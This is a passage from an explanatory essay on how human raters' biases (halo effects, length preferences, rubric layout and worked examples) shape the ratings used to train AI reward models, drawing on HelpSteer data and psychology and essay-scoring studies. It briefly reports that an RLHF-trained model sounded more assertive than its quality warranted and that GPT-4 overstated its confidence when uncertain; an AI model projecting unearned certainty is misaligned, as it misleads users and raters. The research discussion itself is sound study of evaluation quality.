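So two panels' scores for the same attribute would correlate at about 0.92, slightly less than one panel's scores for two different attributes, which correlate at 0.94. Campbell and Fiske's method requires the same-attribute correlation to be higher.

If the raters' errors in correctness and helpfulness were independent, the two scores could not correlate above about 0.92, even if they measured the same quality. The observed correlation is slightly higher, which suggests that some errors affect both scores. This is weak evidence, because the margin is small and kappa is only approximately a correlation. However, NVIDIA raised kappa by removing many ratings that disagreed. Two new panels of raters would probably correlate at less than 0.92, which would widen the margin.

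Errors can affect both scores without a halo effect. A rater who overlooks a false claim will score the response too high for correctness and then, reasonably, too high for helpfulness. A better test would correlate one rater's correctness scores with a different rater's helpfulness scores for the same responses. If a single rater's two scores correlate much more strongly than that, something about the rater is adding to the correlation. Researchers could run this test on individual ratings, but not on averaged scores.

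Whichever explanation is right, the released helpfulness and correctness scores contain almost the same information. A developer who weights both is largely counting one judgement twice, and any bias the raters share about helpfulness will probably affect the correctness scores too.

### What the fall for verbosity means

The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 to 0.06. Correcting for imperfect agreement between raters raises the second figure only to about 0.07, so the low correlation is not due to noise in the scores. Wang and colleagues welcome the change because a reward model trained on the data should learn that length contributes little to helpfulness.

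It's tempting to credit the rubric, on the theory that raters who can record length separately stop rewarding it in their overall score. But the raters of both datasets had a verbosity scale, so its presence cannot explain a difference between them. To test the theory, some raters would have to give only an overall rating of the same responses, and neither project included such a group. Several other things did change:

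- The average response tripled in length, from 497 to 1,493 characters. Adding a sentence to a very short answer often supplies something it lacked, and this is less likely when the answer is already long.
- The first dataset's prompts averaged about 2,500 characters, with a supplied text to work from. The second dataset's prompts averaged about 700 and were mostly conversational.
- There were more raters, who scored responses in pairs, and NVIDIA filtered their ratings for agreement.
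- The new guidelines included checkboxes for irrelevant information and for repetition, which gave raters specific reasons to mark down padding.

A correlation near zero also doesn't mean that raters ignore length. Suppose they give a helpfulness score of 4 to responses with a verbosity of 2, and a helpfulness score of 2 to responses with a verbosity of 0 or 4. If there are equally many responses at each extreme, the correlation is zero, even though responses of the wrong length score two points lower. The guidelines make this pattern plausible. They define verbosity relative to what the user would expect, so two responses of equal length can get different verbosity scores. The middle of the scale, 2, is a length "adequate for conveying a full response", and the average verbosity score in HelpSteer2 was 2.00.

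Raters' written explanations suggest that length still mattered. Wang and colleagues also asked raters to choose the better response in each HelpSteer2 pair and explain why. A language model sorted the explanations by topic and classified 23.6% as discussing verbosity. If some raters praised detail while others praised brevity, these preferences would largely cancel out in the average.

### Two worked examples that point in different directions

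The verbosity scale itself is neutral. A response can earn a 4 through "rich and insightful detail" as easily as through repetition, and a wrong answer can still be succinct. Raters also learn from worked examples, however, and one of those in the HelpSteer2 guidelines is not neutral about length. The prompt gives a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, "Yes or No". The guidelines score two responses:

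| Attribute | "No" | "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4 | 3 |
| Correctness | 4 | 4 |
| Coherence | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | 0 | 1 |
| Verbosity | 0 | 2 |

Both responses are safe, correct and coherent, but the full sentence scores one point lower for helpfulness. The only other recorded differences are that it is longer and its language is slightly more complex. A rater could reasonably conclude from this example that shorter answers are more helpful when they contain the same information.

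The full sentence could instead have lost its point for ignoring the requested format, since the prompt asked for "Yes or No". But the guidelines count following the prompt's requirements as part of correctness, and both responses got full marks for correctness. A developer looking at the scores would see a preference for brevity in the helpfulness ratings, and verbosity and complexity would be the only other attributes that could explain it.

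The blue-light example from the first dataset has the opposite pattern. The copied sentence has a verbosity of 1 and a helpfulness of 0, while two fuller summaries each have a verbosity of 2 and a helpfulness of 4. The short response deserved its low score because it left the task undone. Still, the longer responses were rated more helpful in the 2023 example, and the shorter one was rated more helpful in the 2024 example, which matches the direction in which the correlation moved between the datasets. This is weak evidence that the examples caused the change, because each set of guidelines had further examples and much else was different. The "No" example does establish that a rubric with a neutral length scale can still contain an instruction to favour one length over another.

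Developers can also reintroduce length as a factor through the weights they choose. In the conference version of *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues searched for the weights that gave their reward models the best score on a benchmark. The resulting weight on verbosity was −0.4 for one model and −0.33 for another.

### How agreement rose

The table shows how the agreement between HelpSteer2 raters changed over the course of the project.

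| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa at first | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| Kappa after improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| Kappa after final filtering | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

This is a weighted form of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

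$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap between two raters}}{\text{average squared gap expected by chance}}.$$

The raters were not necessarily less consistent about coherence than about helpfulness, even though the final kappa for coherence is lower. When most responses score near 4, two scores picked at random will be close together, so the denominator of kappa is small and ordinary disagreements lower kappa a lot. A rough calculation from the kappas and standard deviations puts the typical gap between two raters at about 0.9 points on all five scales, so the difference in kappa mostly reflects how much the responses varied. A gap of 0.9 is still a problem for coherence, because it is larger than the typical difference between responses.

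The gains came from three kinds of change. First, NVIDIA and Scale AI clarified how the guidelines applied to difficult cases, such as whether coherence should take earlier turns of the conversation into account. Either answer would make raters agree more, so the higher kappa can't show that they chose the better definition. Second, Scale AI removed raters whom it considered untrustworthy or who often disagreed with the others. Third, the project filtered the ratings, keeping only the three for each response that agreed most and later dropping any pair of responses where the remaining helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. In all, NVIDIA and Scale AI discarded about half of the ratings.

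Filtering for agreement can strengthen a bias that raters share. Suppose three raters score a padded answer 4, 3 and 1 for helpfulness. The first two mistake its length for thoroughness, and the third notices the padding. Because the gap is more than two points, two more raters score the answer, and both give it a 4. Keeping the three scores that agree most leaves 4, 4 and 4, which raises the average from 3.2 to 4. The response then passes the final agreement filter, and the data no longer include the score from the rater who noticed the padding.

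In other cases, the rater who disagrees has been careless, and filtering improves the data. Some evidence suggests this happened often in HelpSteer2, since reward models trained on the filtered preferences scored slightly higher on a benchmark. This result doesn't rule out a shared bias, because the people who labelled the benchmark could have had the same bias.

Filtering the preferences that Wang and colleagues collected for the same pairs raised the measured agreement between raters, though no rater changed their mind. The raters' original choices had a kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three most similar choices for each pair and dropping pairs with a wide spread raised it to 0.843. Dropping pairs whose average choice rounded to a tie raised it to 0.878.

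Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the unfiltered HelpSteer2 ratings in *Diverging Preferences*. They treated the difference between a rater's helpfulness scores for two responses as that rater's preference. Kappa for these preferences was 0.389, and raters disagreed substantively about which response was better in 24% of pairs. This kappa is not directly comparable with the 0.791 for helpfulness, because a difference between two scores contains the errors of both. In a sample of 50 such disagreements, they identified verbosity as a likely cause in 44%, formatting in 32% and errors in the responses in only 24%, allowing more than one cause per case.

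They conclude that most disagreement comes from differences in taste, which reward modelling usually treats as noise. Filtering removed many of the cases where raters disagreed most, and length was the most common reason for disagreeing, so the data behind the verbosity result may make length look less important to raters than it was.

One possible bias remained after both the separate ratings and the filtering. Raters gave the second response they saw a higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of pairs, and the first a higher score in 33.9%. Overall, they preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that raters may favour what they read last. If the second explanation is right, rating attributes separately did not reduce the bias, because the gap is 5.4 points for helpfulness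 scores and 5.1 for overall preferences. A developer can find and remove this bias because the order of responses is easy to record and randomise, but most other qualities that might sway raters are harder to isolate.

### The 2025 guidelines

NVIDIA continued the series with a much larger dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). More than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions compared 40,476 pairs of responses, which now included programming tasks and 13 languages besides English. The raters still scored five attributes, now from 1 to 5, but as a step towards an overall preference, and the released dataset consists of those overall preferences.

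The new guidelines define helpfulness as a rating that "accounts for all other axes above" and anything else that matters. Raters who follow them should produce a high correlation between correctness and helpfulness, so that correlation would no longer be evidence of a halo effect or of anything else about the raters.

Raters are also told that the verbosity score should normally have no direct effect on which response they prefer. They should instead mark down a response under coherence if irrelevant detail makes it too long, and under correctness if it is too short to include important information. This is a sensible way to judge length by its consequences. But it also deliberately moves part of the influence of length into two other scores, where setting the verbosity weight to zero does not remove it. If raters are wrong about which details are irrelevant, the error will show up as a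 difference in coherence scores.

The guidelines tell raters to slightly prefer the shorter response when two seem tied, and the 2024 preference guidelines contain the same rule. A rater might have inferred this preference for brevity from the "No" example, but here it is an explicit instruction. Anyone who reads the guidelines can see it and disagree with it, which is an advantage over a habit that raters share without knowing. In the preference data, however, a choice made under this rule looks like any other slight preference.

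Instructions for particular tasks may also have affected how often raters mentioned length. For programming tasks, the guidelines asked raters to check whether the code had enough comments. Raters used words about length in 38.0% of their explanations for these tasks, compared with 31.3% for general ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the added instruction, although programming tasks differ from general ones in other ways.

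The ratings also differed by vendor. Scale AI's raters, who handled the general, scientific and programming tasks, most often judged one response clearly "better". Raters from the company Translated handled the multilingual tasks, and their judgements clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts may just have been easier, so the responses differed less in quality. Kappa was high for both groups, at 0.857 for the multilingual tasks and between 0.894 and 0.897 for the others. If the vendors' training did cause the difference, each group had learned its own way of using the scale, and the agreement within each group did not reveal this. NVIDIA could have tested this explanation by having both vendors rate some of the same pairs.

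## Experiments on whether people judge attributes separately

The HelpSteer statistics don't show whether raters judged correctness and helpfulness separately. A researcher can test this directly by changing one quality, holding another fixed, and checking whether ratings of the fixed quality change.

### The halo effect in ratings of people

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920). Part of his evidence came from a judge who rated 137 aviation cadets on several qualities. According to an early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, the judge's ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.51 with ratings of physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. Thorndike thought correlations like these were too high and too uniform to come from the cadets themselves. He concluded that judges form a general impression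 of a person and let it influence each rating.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, pointed out that such correlations do not prove that a halo effect exists, since good qualities may really occur together. They therefore ran an experiment in which 118 students at the University of Michigan watched a seven-minute interview with a Belgian psychology instructor. Half saw a version in which he was warm and respectful towards his students, and half saw one in which he was cold and said he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. The participants rated how much they would like him as a teacher, and then how appealing they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

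Liking averaged 5.48 on an eight-point scale for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. The published test statistics imply that warmth raised the ratings of appearance by about 0.9 standard deviations and those of mannerisms and accent by about 0.7, compared with 1.6 for liking itself. Nisbett and Wilson also showed the interviews without sound to 34 other students, in case he had smiled more in the warm role. These students rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both versions, but they could not judge his accent without sound.

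The students were unaware of the effect. Most of those asked said that how much they liked him had not affected their other ratings. Students who saw the cold version tended to believe the reverse, that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. If raters of AI responses have as little insight, their written explanations are weak evidence of what influenced them. A rater could sincerely report disliking a response because of its errors, when the dislike came first and made the errors seem more likely.

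Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak halo effect, in which people use their general impression to guess at qualities they know little about, from a strong one, in which the impression changes how they judge qualities they can observe for themselves. A rater using a rubric who trusts an unchecked claim because the response reads well is guessing, and a reliable source might be enough to correct the guess. More information may not help if the impression also changes how the rater judges what is already visible in the response.

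### Responses paired with the wrong prompt

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, looked for a halo effect and leakage in ratings of AI responses. They hired crowdworkers to check 900 texts for ten types of error, including factual errors, irrelevance, repetition and self-contradiction. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were human-written references. The crowdworkers answered yes or no for each type of error, and a separate group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5.

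The instructions already included two obvious precautions against a halo effect. They told raters to judge the criteria separately where possible, so a correct but irrelevant response should pass on factuality and fail on relevance. They also told raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

To test whether raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced a model's response with its response to a different prompt. Raters scored the misplaced response below the other response in the pair more than 97% of the time. They correctly marked it down for irrelevance and for misrepresenting the request, but not for repetition. But they also marked misplaced responses more often as factually wrong and as self-contradictory. Neither fault depends on the prompt, so this looks like a halo effect. The researchers suspect that raters quickly decided a response was bad and then expected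 it to contain more errors.

The result for factuality has another possible explanation. Raters could have judged the response against the wrong prompt, even though the instructions asked them to judge factuality independently of the request. A stated weight of two kilograms, for example, may be true of one product but false of the product named in that prompt. Self-contradiction is better evidence of a halo effect, because raters can detect it without reading the prompt. Answering the wrong question is also an unusually serious fault, so the test does not show how large the effect is for responses that at least address the request.

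### Hidden instructions to sound certain

Hosking and colleagues next varied the tone of the responses by giving the models instructions that the raters could not see. One instruction was to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain", and another was to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Two more were to use simple or complex language. These instructions might change how many errors the responses actually contained, so the three researchers checked 300 responses for each type of error themselves. The table shows how often the raters and the researchers each found a factual error, excluding responses that refused to answer.

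| Hidden instruction | Crowd raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd raters missed most of the errors in the ordinary responses and nearly all of those in the assertive ones. They ranked the three versions in the opposite order from the researchers. Using these factuality scores as a reward would favour the assertive responses, which contained the most errors by the researchers' count. Assertiveness had leaked into the factuality score, so no positive weight on that score would have corrected the order. The cautious responses may have had fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims.

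The pattern was similar for errors that raters could spot without outside information. Difficulty looking up facts, which would make this the weak form of the halo effect, may therefore not fully explain it. Crowd raters found inconsistencies with the request, which they could spot by comparing the response with the prompt, in 8.5% of cautious responses, against the researchers' 14.6%, and in 2.6% of assertive ones, against 19.3%. They found repetition in 1.2% of assertive responses, where the researchers found it in 10.5%. Reference material alone might not remove the effect of tone.

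Complex language, by contrast, did not make crowd raters more likely to overlook factual errors. They found errors in 5.1% of the simply worded responses and 4.4% of the complex ones, while the researchers found them in 25.0% and 18.6%. A style that sounds expert therefore does not always raise factuality scores. Complexity did seem to hide repetition, which the raters found in 3.2% of complex responses and the researchers in 15.2%.

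The researchers' figures are imprecise. If they divided their 300 responses evenly among the five versions (four instructions and none), each rate is based on at most 60 responses and has a standard error of about five percentage points. The assertive responses may not have contained more factual errors than the cautious ones. The change in how many errors the raters missed is better supported, because the gap between the two groups' rates was about 17 points wider for assertive responses than for cautious ones, or roughly 2.2 standard errors.

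The raters also seem to have had little time to look for errors. They earned £0.60 for each pair of responses, and Hosking and colleagues report median pay of over £13 an hour, so the typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, raters had to read the prompt and both responses and check each response for several types of error, so they were unlikely to check facts thoroughly. Haste can explain why they missed so many errors. It doesn't by itself explain why they missed more when the response sounded confident, though it may have led them to use tone as a shortcut.

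Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores, so asking raters for an overall preference would not have avoided the problem. Llama 2, the only model in the experiment that Hosking and colleagues describe as trained with full RLHF, was more assertive than other models with the same quality score. They see this as evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality, but call it preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

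### What an error checklist does to the overall score

The raters who checked for errors also gave each response an overall score. For almost every type of error, these scores correlated more strongly with the error marks than did the scores from the group that never saw the list of errors. Hosking and colleagues interpret this as priming, in which the list draws attention to particular faults and so changes what raters mean by overall quality.

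Priming raters with a checklist could be useful if it leads them to give facts more weight, though it could also lead them to neglect whatever the checklist leaves out. When Hosking and colleagues used one group's error marks to predict the other group's overall scores, a refusal lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistencies had much smaller effects. The separate ratings thus revealed a weakness in overall preferences, although the small effect of factual errors may partly reflect how poorly the crowd detected them.

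The comparison probably overstates the effect, because the error marks and one set of overall scores came from the same people. A rater who wrongly thinks a response contains a factual error will mark the error and lower the overall score, so the two would be correlated even without priming. A cleaner comparison would use error marks from a third group. The average scores for each model offer a little more evidence. Raters without the checklist put Falcon 40B slightly ahead of MPT 30B, by 3.79 to 3.76. Those with the checklist preferred MPT by 3.77 to 3.66, and they had found irrelevant material in 6.9% of Falcon's responses and 2.2% of MPT's. Priming would shift the scores in this direction, but the change is small enough that it could be chance, and in the later experiment on tone both groups ranked the models in essentially the same order.

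HelpSteer's raters scored helpfulness alongside the other attributes, so their helpfulness scores may differ from what the same people would have given without a rubric. If so, attribute weights fitted to those scores would partly reflect the rubric's influence rather than users' own priorities.

### Why agreement did not expose the missed errors

Hosking and colleagues measured inter-rater agreement in their first experiment with Gwet's AC1, an alternative to Cohen's kappa. It was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factuality, a range they describe as good. For yes-or-no marks by two raters, the formula is the same as for kappa, except that chance agreement is

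$$P_e = 2\pi(1-\pi),$$

where $\pi$ is the share of all marks that are "yes".

When "yes" is rare, raters can score well on this measure without detecting anything. If two raters each marked a random 16% of responses as factually wrong without reading them, they would agree on about 73% of responses, mostly because neither marked an error. $P_e$ would be about 0.27, and their AC1 about 0.63. The attention checks confirm that Hosking's raters did read the responses, but their AC1 of 0.64 for factuality is no evidence that they found the errors, because random marking gives nearly the same score.

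Hosking and colleagues took the most common answer among the four raters of each text, which could have made error detection worse. Suppose each rater independently notices a given error 30% of the time. A majority of five raters will catch it only 16% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 2% of the time. Adding raters lowers the detection rate here even though they share no bias, because majority voting discards any error that most raters miss. Counting an error if any of the five raters marks it would catch 83%, but would also produce more false alarms. A developer who collects yes-or-no attribute ratings should therefore check the voting rule before attributing every missed error to the raters.

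### Later models and other surface features

These effects may differ in size for current systems. Hosking and colleagues tested models from 2023 and hired crowdworkers rather than trained specialists. They also acted as their own experts and acknowledge that their judgements were not strictly unbiased. They knew what they were testing and could recognise an assertive response from its wording. Independent fact-checkers working from a fixed set of sources would be a better standard.

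*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024), a later study, suggests that a confident tone is a poor guide to accuracy. It had GPT-4 reassess political statements that journalists had fact-checked, then compared how assertive the model's explanations sounded with how certain the model was. How assertive the explanations sounded to human readers was only weakly related to the model's internal certainty, and the model was especially prone to overstate its confidence when it was uncertain. A rater who rewards a confident tone would therefore favor some of the answers that most needed checking. The study did not test whether tone changed raters' factuality scores, so it supports only part of Hosking's result.

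Ratings can also vary with other surface features, such as emojis. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), a study of emotional text generation, people gave higher ratings to systems that used more emojis, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Each additional emoji was associated with a rise of 0.159 points. The top-rated system, Gemma-3-27B, led Gemini-2.0-Flash by 0.22 points, which is less than the difference associated with two emojis. The correlation doesn't show that emojis caused the higher ratings, and emojis may make a message more expressive. But a developer who thought the ratings measured general emotional skill would mostly have been rewarding emoji use.

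The three raters in that study, unlike a panel with a strong shared bias, also disagreed about which systems were best. The correlations between their rankings ranged from −0.36 to 0.07, and removing one rater changed the winner in two of three cases. A surface feature can therefore affect the average even when agreement is low. Model judges also make halo-like errors. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that famous endorsers shifted the judges' scores by 12 to 13 percentage points, and *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports that verdicts on named criteria changed when the author label changed.

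### Detailed rubrics in essay scoring

Teachers have long scored essays on separate criteria, so research on essay marking can show whether detailed rubrics prevent a halo effect. In *Pursuing fair writing assessment*, Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment by Rezaei and Lovorn with two altered graduate-level texts. One had good grammar and spelling but did not address the required content, while the other addressed the content but had poor grammar and spelling. Raters scored the first text high for content and the second low, even when they used a rubric. Trüb and colleagues also review an experiment in which changing only the spelling affected scores for five other criteria, including the support of arguments.

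These experiments identify the cause clearly, but they use a few artificially altered texts. Trüb and colleagues used 35 unaltered stories by twelve- and thirteen-year-olds learning English in school. Each of 200 trainee teachers scored four of the stories on nine criteria, each with a five-point scale and written descriptions. Trüb and colleagues compared these scores with those of intensively trained experts to see which qualities of a text influenced the trainees' scores on each criterion.

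Spelling and vocabulary influenced the scores for other criteria most, and punctuation had a smaller effect. The trainees' scores for communicative effect, grammatical complexity and grammatical correctness depended mainly on other qualities of the text, not on the quality being rated, as scored by the experts. A developer who saw only the rubric would think that the grammar scores measured grammar.

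An earlier analysis by the same group may help explain the direction of the effect. Trainee teachers' scores correlated with the experts' at 0.60 for vocabulary but at only 0.34 for the criterion they judged least accurately. The trainees also judged coherence and level of detail less accurately than spelling. The easily visible qualities influenced the scores for the others. If AI ratings work the same way, length, formatting and tone are more likely to affect scores for correctness than the reverse.

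Some of the apparent halo in unaltered texts could come from errors in the experts' scores. The experts' agreement on the scales ranged from 0.78 to 0.94. Suppose spelling and coherence truly correlate at 0.5 and the experts measure coherence with a reliability of 0.78. By the earlier formula for noisy attribute scores, a regression would then give spelling a weight of about 0.14 even if the trainees judged coherence perfectly. Altered texts avoid this problem because the researcher knows what changed. Since both kinds of study find that spelling affects other scores, measurement error is unlikely to explain the whole result.

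*Testing teacher judgments comprehensively*, a larger study of 315 German and Swiss trainee teachers, reports more encouraging results. The trainees' 6,300 judgements ranked texts with medium to high accuracy on both separate criteria and overall scores. However, language quality and content affected the scores for other criteria. Teachers who spent more time and moved back and forth between essays were more accurate, while those who reported more experience tended to be less accurate. Because the teachers chose how to work, the extra time may not have caused the greater accuracy. The results do suggest that a company buying AI ratings should not assume that experienced raters are free of halo effects.

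The trainees in Trüb's study had little experience, and 77% had never assessed an English text. The experts were much better trained, but they set the standard for measuring the halo effect, so the study could not test whether they were free of it or detect any halo effect they shared with the trainees.

### The case for separate judgements

Separate ratings can still be better than an overall score, even if they influence one another. In *Raters' perceptions of rating scales criteria* (2022), raters who gave essays a single score paid attention to all aspects of the writing but based the score mainly on content and organisation. A rubric records at least some of the other observations, which a single score leaves out. This fits Dawes's argument that people are better at noticing relevant features than at combining them.

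Analytic rubrics may also make markers more consistent. *A Retrospective Cohort Analysis Comparing Analytic and Holistic Marking Rubrics* (2024) examined 325 marks for medical students' research projects. Two markers' scores differed by an average of 6.63 points with a holistic rubric and 3.46 with an analytic one. The holistic marks came from 2016 to 2018 and the analytic ones from 2019 to 2021. The average difference was already falling before the change, from 8.04 to 5.60, and was 5.04 in the first year of the analytic rubric, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Closer agreement also doesn't show that the marks were more accurate.

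The clearest comparison for AI responses comes from Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. The same group of workers did two tasks. In one, they marked the parts of an answer that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, marked factual errors, and noted missing information. In the other, they compared answers and chose the better one. Two workers marked each of 300 answers, and their agreement was as follows:

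- 83% of clauses, on whether they were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent.
- 92% of sentences, on whether they contained an incorrect or unverifiable fact.
- 85% of answers, on whether they were complete.

These are raw percentages. A rough correction for chance, based on how often workers marked each kind of error in the rest of the data, gives kappas of about 0.66, 0.8 and 0.6. Wu and colleagues report lower agreement for the comparisons but give no figure, so the size of the difference is unknown. They attribute the difference to the more concrete definitions of the separate errors. They had selected 15 workers whose annotations met their own standard, which would tend to raise agreement, but the same workers did both tasks, so this cannot explain the difference. Both tasks took roughly six minutes per question, and the language model trained on the separate marks made fewer errors than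 the one trained on comparisons.

The workers had much more help than Hosking's raters. They had passages containing the relevant information, a human-written reference answer, and guidelines that required them to highlight each error in as short a stretch of text as possible. Under the guidelines, a claim counted as a factual error only if it conflicted with the passages or was missing from them, so a claim that repeated a passage's mistake would not count. Workers checked facts only in text they had not marked as irrelevant or repetitive, so a false and irrelevant claim counted only as irrelevant. This rule prevents one fault from lowering two scores, but it also makes the factuality score depend on the worker's judgement of relevance.

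Separate ratings do not always help raters who receive less careful support. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Scoring several qualities independently significantly improved evaluation by language models, especially for factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve evaluation by crowdworkers.

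The difference between this result and Wu and Hu's could come from the raters, the sources they had, the time they spent, or the requirement to highlight each error. Wu and Hu also did not test whether a confident tone made their workers miss factual errors. A direct test would keep Hosking's hidden instructions about tone, but give some raters reference passages and require some to highlight each error. If the passages closed most of the gap between cautious and assertive responses, developers could reduce the leakage by providing evidence. If the gap remained, they would need automated fact-checks or a correction based on a separate measure of assertiveness.

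## Experiments that change the instructions or the list of criteria

Most of the experiments so far changed the responses but gave every rater the same rubric. They can detect leakage, but they can't show how much of a shared bias comes from the rubric. Measuring that requires giving raters different instructions for the same items. Hosking's comparison of raters with and without an error checklist was a limited test of this kind. Other researchers have varied the layout and wording of the questions, the worked examples and the criteria, although mostly for tasks other than rating AI responses.

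### Identical definitions in different layouts

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, asked 917 people in the United States to judge whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. A tweet could have both attributes, either one or neither. All the annotators read the same definitions and saw example tweets. Only the layout of the two questions differed, and the researchers assigned it at random. Each of 3,000 tweets received three judgements under each of five layouts, with these results:

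| Layout | Marked offensive | Marked as hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

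Moving the questions from one screen to two raised the share of tweets marked offensive by about seven percentage points. This is a shared bias, because recruiting more annotators for either layout would not close the gap. Most people would not think of the layout as part of the rubric, and the definitions were the same in all five versions.

One possible explanation is satisficing, the survey researchers' term for settling for an answer that seems good enough. Someone who has ticked one box on a screen may feel finished with that tweet. Fatigue could explain part of the effect of order. Annotators who judged all their tweets for hate speech before judging them for offensive language marked fewer as offensive than annotators who started with offensive language. The experiment doesn't test either explanation or show which layout gives the right answer.

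The direction of the effect is also hard to predict. Kern and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Beck and others in which the offensive share was 40.0% with one screen and 35.4% or 33.8% with separate screens, depending on the order. In the later experiment, separate screens raised the share. So a developer probably can't use a correction factor from someone else's project.

The researchers trained copies of BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each layout to test whether the tilt carried over to the models. They measured agreement between the models' predictions on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For offensive language, models trained on one-screen labels agreed with the other models at 0.68 to 0.75, while models trained on the other four layouts agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90, so the layout had changed what the models learned. For hate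 speech, agreement between all pairs was 0.75 to 0.84, and the one-screen models did not stand out.

The one-screen models also had the lowest accuracy for offensive language, at 0.772 compared with 0.792 to 0.802 for the others. But the test labels came equally from all five layouts, four of which used separate screens. The one-screen models may have scored lower because their predictions differed from the labels typical of separate screens, rather than because they were wrong.

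The raters judged tweets, so the size of the effect may not carry over to AI responses. In the survey research that Kern and colleagues cite, answers to questions about opinions are more sensitive to wording and order than answers to questions about facts. If that holds for rubrics, layout should affect scores for safety or helpfulness more than it affects scores for the correctness of a claim that raters can look up.

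### A differently worded question

The closest experiment to the preference data used in RLHF varied the question itself. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people a simple game in which a delivery vehicle loses points for moving and gains them for collecting coins and reaching its destination. The participants then compared pairs of short routes. The researchers randomly assigned nine people to each of three questions:

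- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

A vehicle may collect more points over a few moves while driving away from the destination, so it has the better immediate outcome even though it made the worse decision. All the participants had learned the same point values, so any difference between the groups came from how they applied them.

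Asking about immediate outcomes caused a small but statistically significant shift in people's choices towards the route with more points. Asking about decision-making also shifted choices in the intended direction, but not significantly. Even the significant result is fragile, because each person judged many pairs and the test compared individual judgements rather than people.

In a version of the game with random events, ten people answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers had written this question to make people consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points it had collected. Its only significant effect was to move choices towards the standard of good decision-making, which a different question was meant to do. Rewording a guideline to fix one bias could similarly introduce another.

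Training had a much stronger effect than rewording. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to calculate one of the two standards and had them practise applying it, their choices followed that standard closely. Professional raters receive training that is closer to this than to rewording, so guidelines could shape their ratings more than the small effects of rewording imply.

But closer adherence did not always produce a better reward function. People trained to count immediate points followed that rule more consistently than untrained people, but the reward function learned from their choices performed worse. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of recovering the point values from comparisons based on immediate points. They could notice the problem because they knew the true point values, whereas a developer collecting ratings of chatbot answers would see only that the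 raters were following the guidelines better.

An experiment for *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot answers, did use AI responses, but it changed what the raters saw rather than their guidelines. People compared the same pairs of responses with and without a label identifying the advertisement. Reliability, measured by comparing the preferences from random halves of the judgements in each condition, was 0.975 with the label and 0.966 without it. Results could be this reproducible within each condition even if the label completely changed which responses people preferred, so reliability within a condition cannot show that the presentation is neutral.

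### Worked examples

HelpSteer2's guidelines include an example in which a one-word answer scores higher for helpfulness than a full sentence. It is not known whether raters generalise from such an example, but experiments have found evidence that people do so when they write.

Parmar and colleagues examined the instructions for 14 datasets that test language understanding. Crowdworkers had written most of the test questions after reading a few examples. On average, 73% of a dataset's examples shared one simple word pattern, and the same pattern appeared in about 61% of the questions the crowdworkers wrote. In five datasets, the pattern was more common in the crowdworkers' questions than in the examples. In one of these, about 36% of the examples asked "What is the name" of something, while nearly 60% of the crowdworkers' questions did.

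This correlation doesn't prove that the examples caused the pattern, because some patterns are just the natural way to ask. A question about the duration of an event will often begin with "how long". Parmar and colleagues therefore asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples in the instructions:

| Pattern | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
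| "How long" (duration of events) | 68% | 38% |
| "What is the name" (resolving references) | 32% | 8% |

The examples substantially increased the use of both patterns, although "how long" was common even without them. They also reduced variety. The students used ten patterns for the duration task without examples and only four with them. The sample was small, and these students were specialists in language processing rather than crowdworkers.

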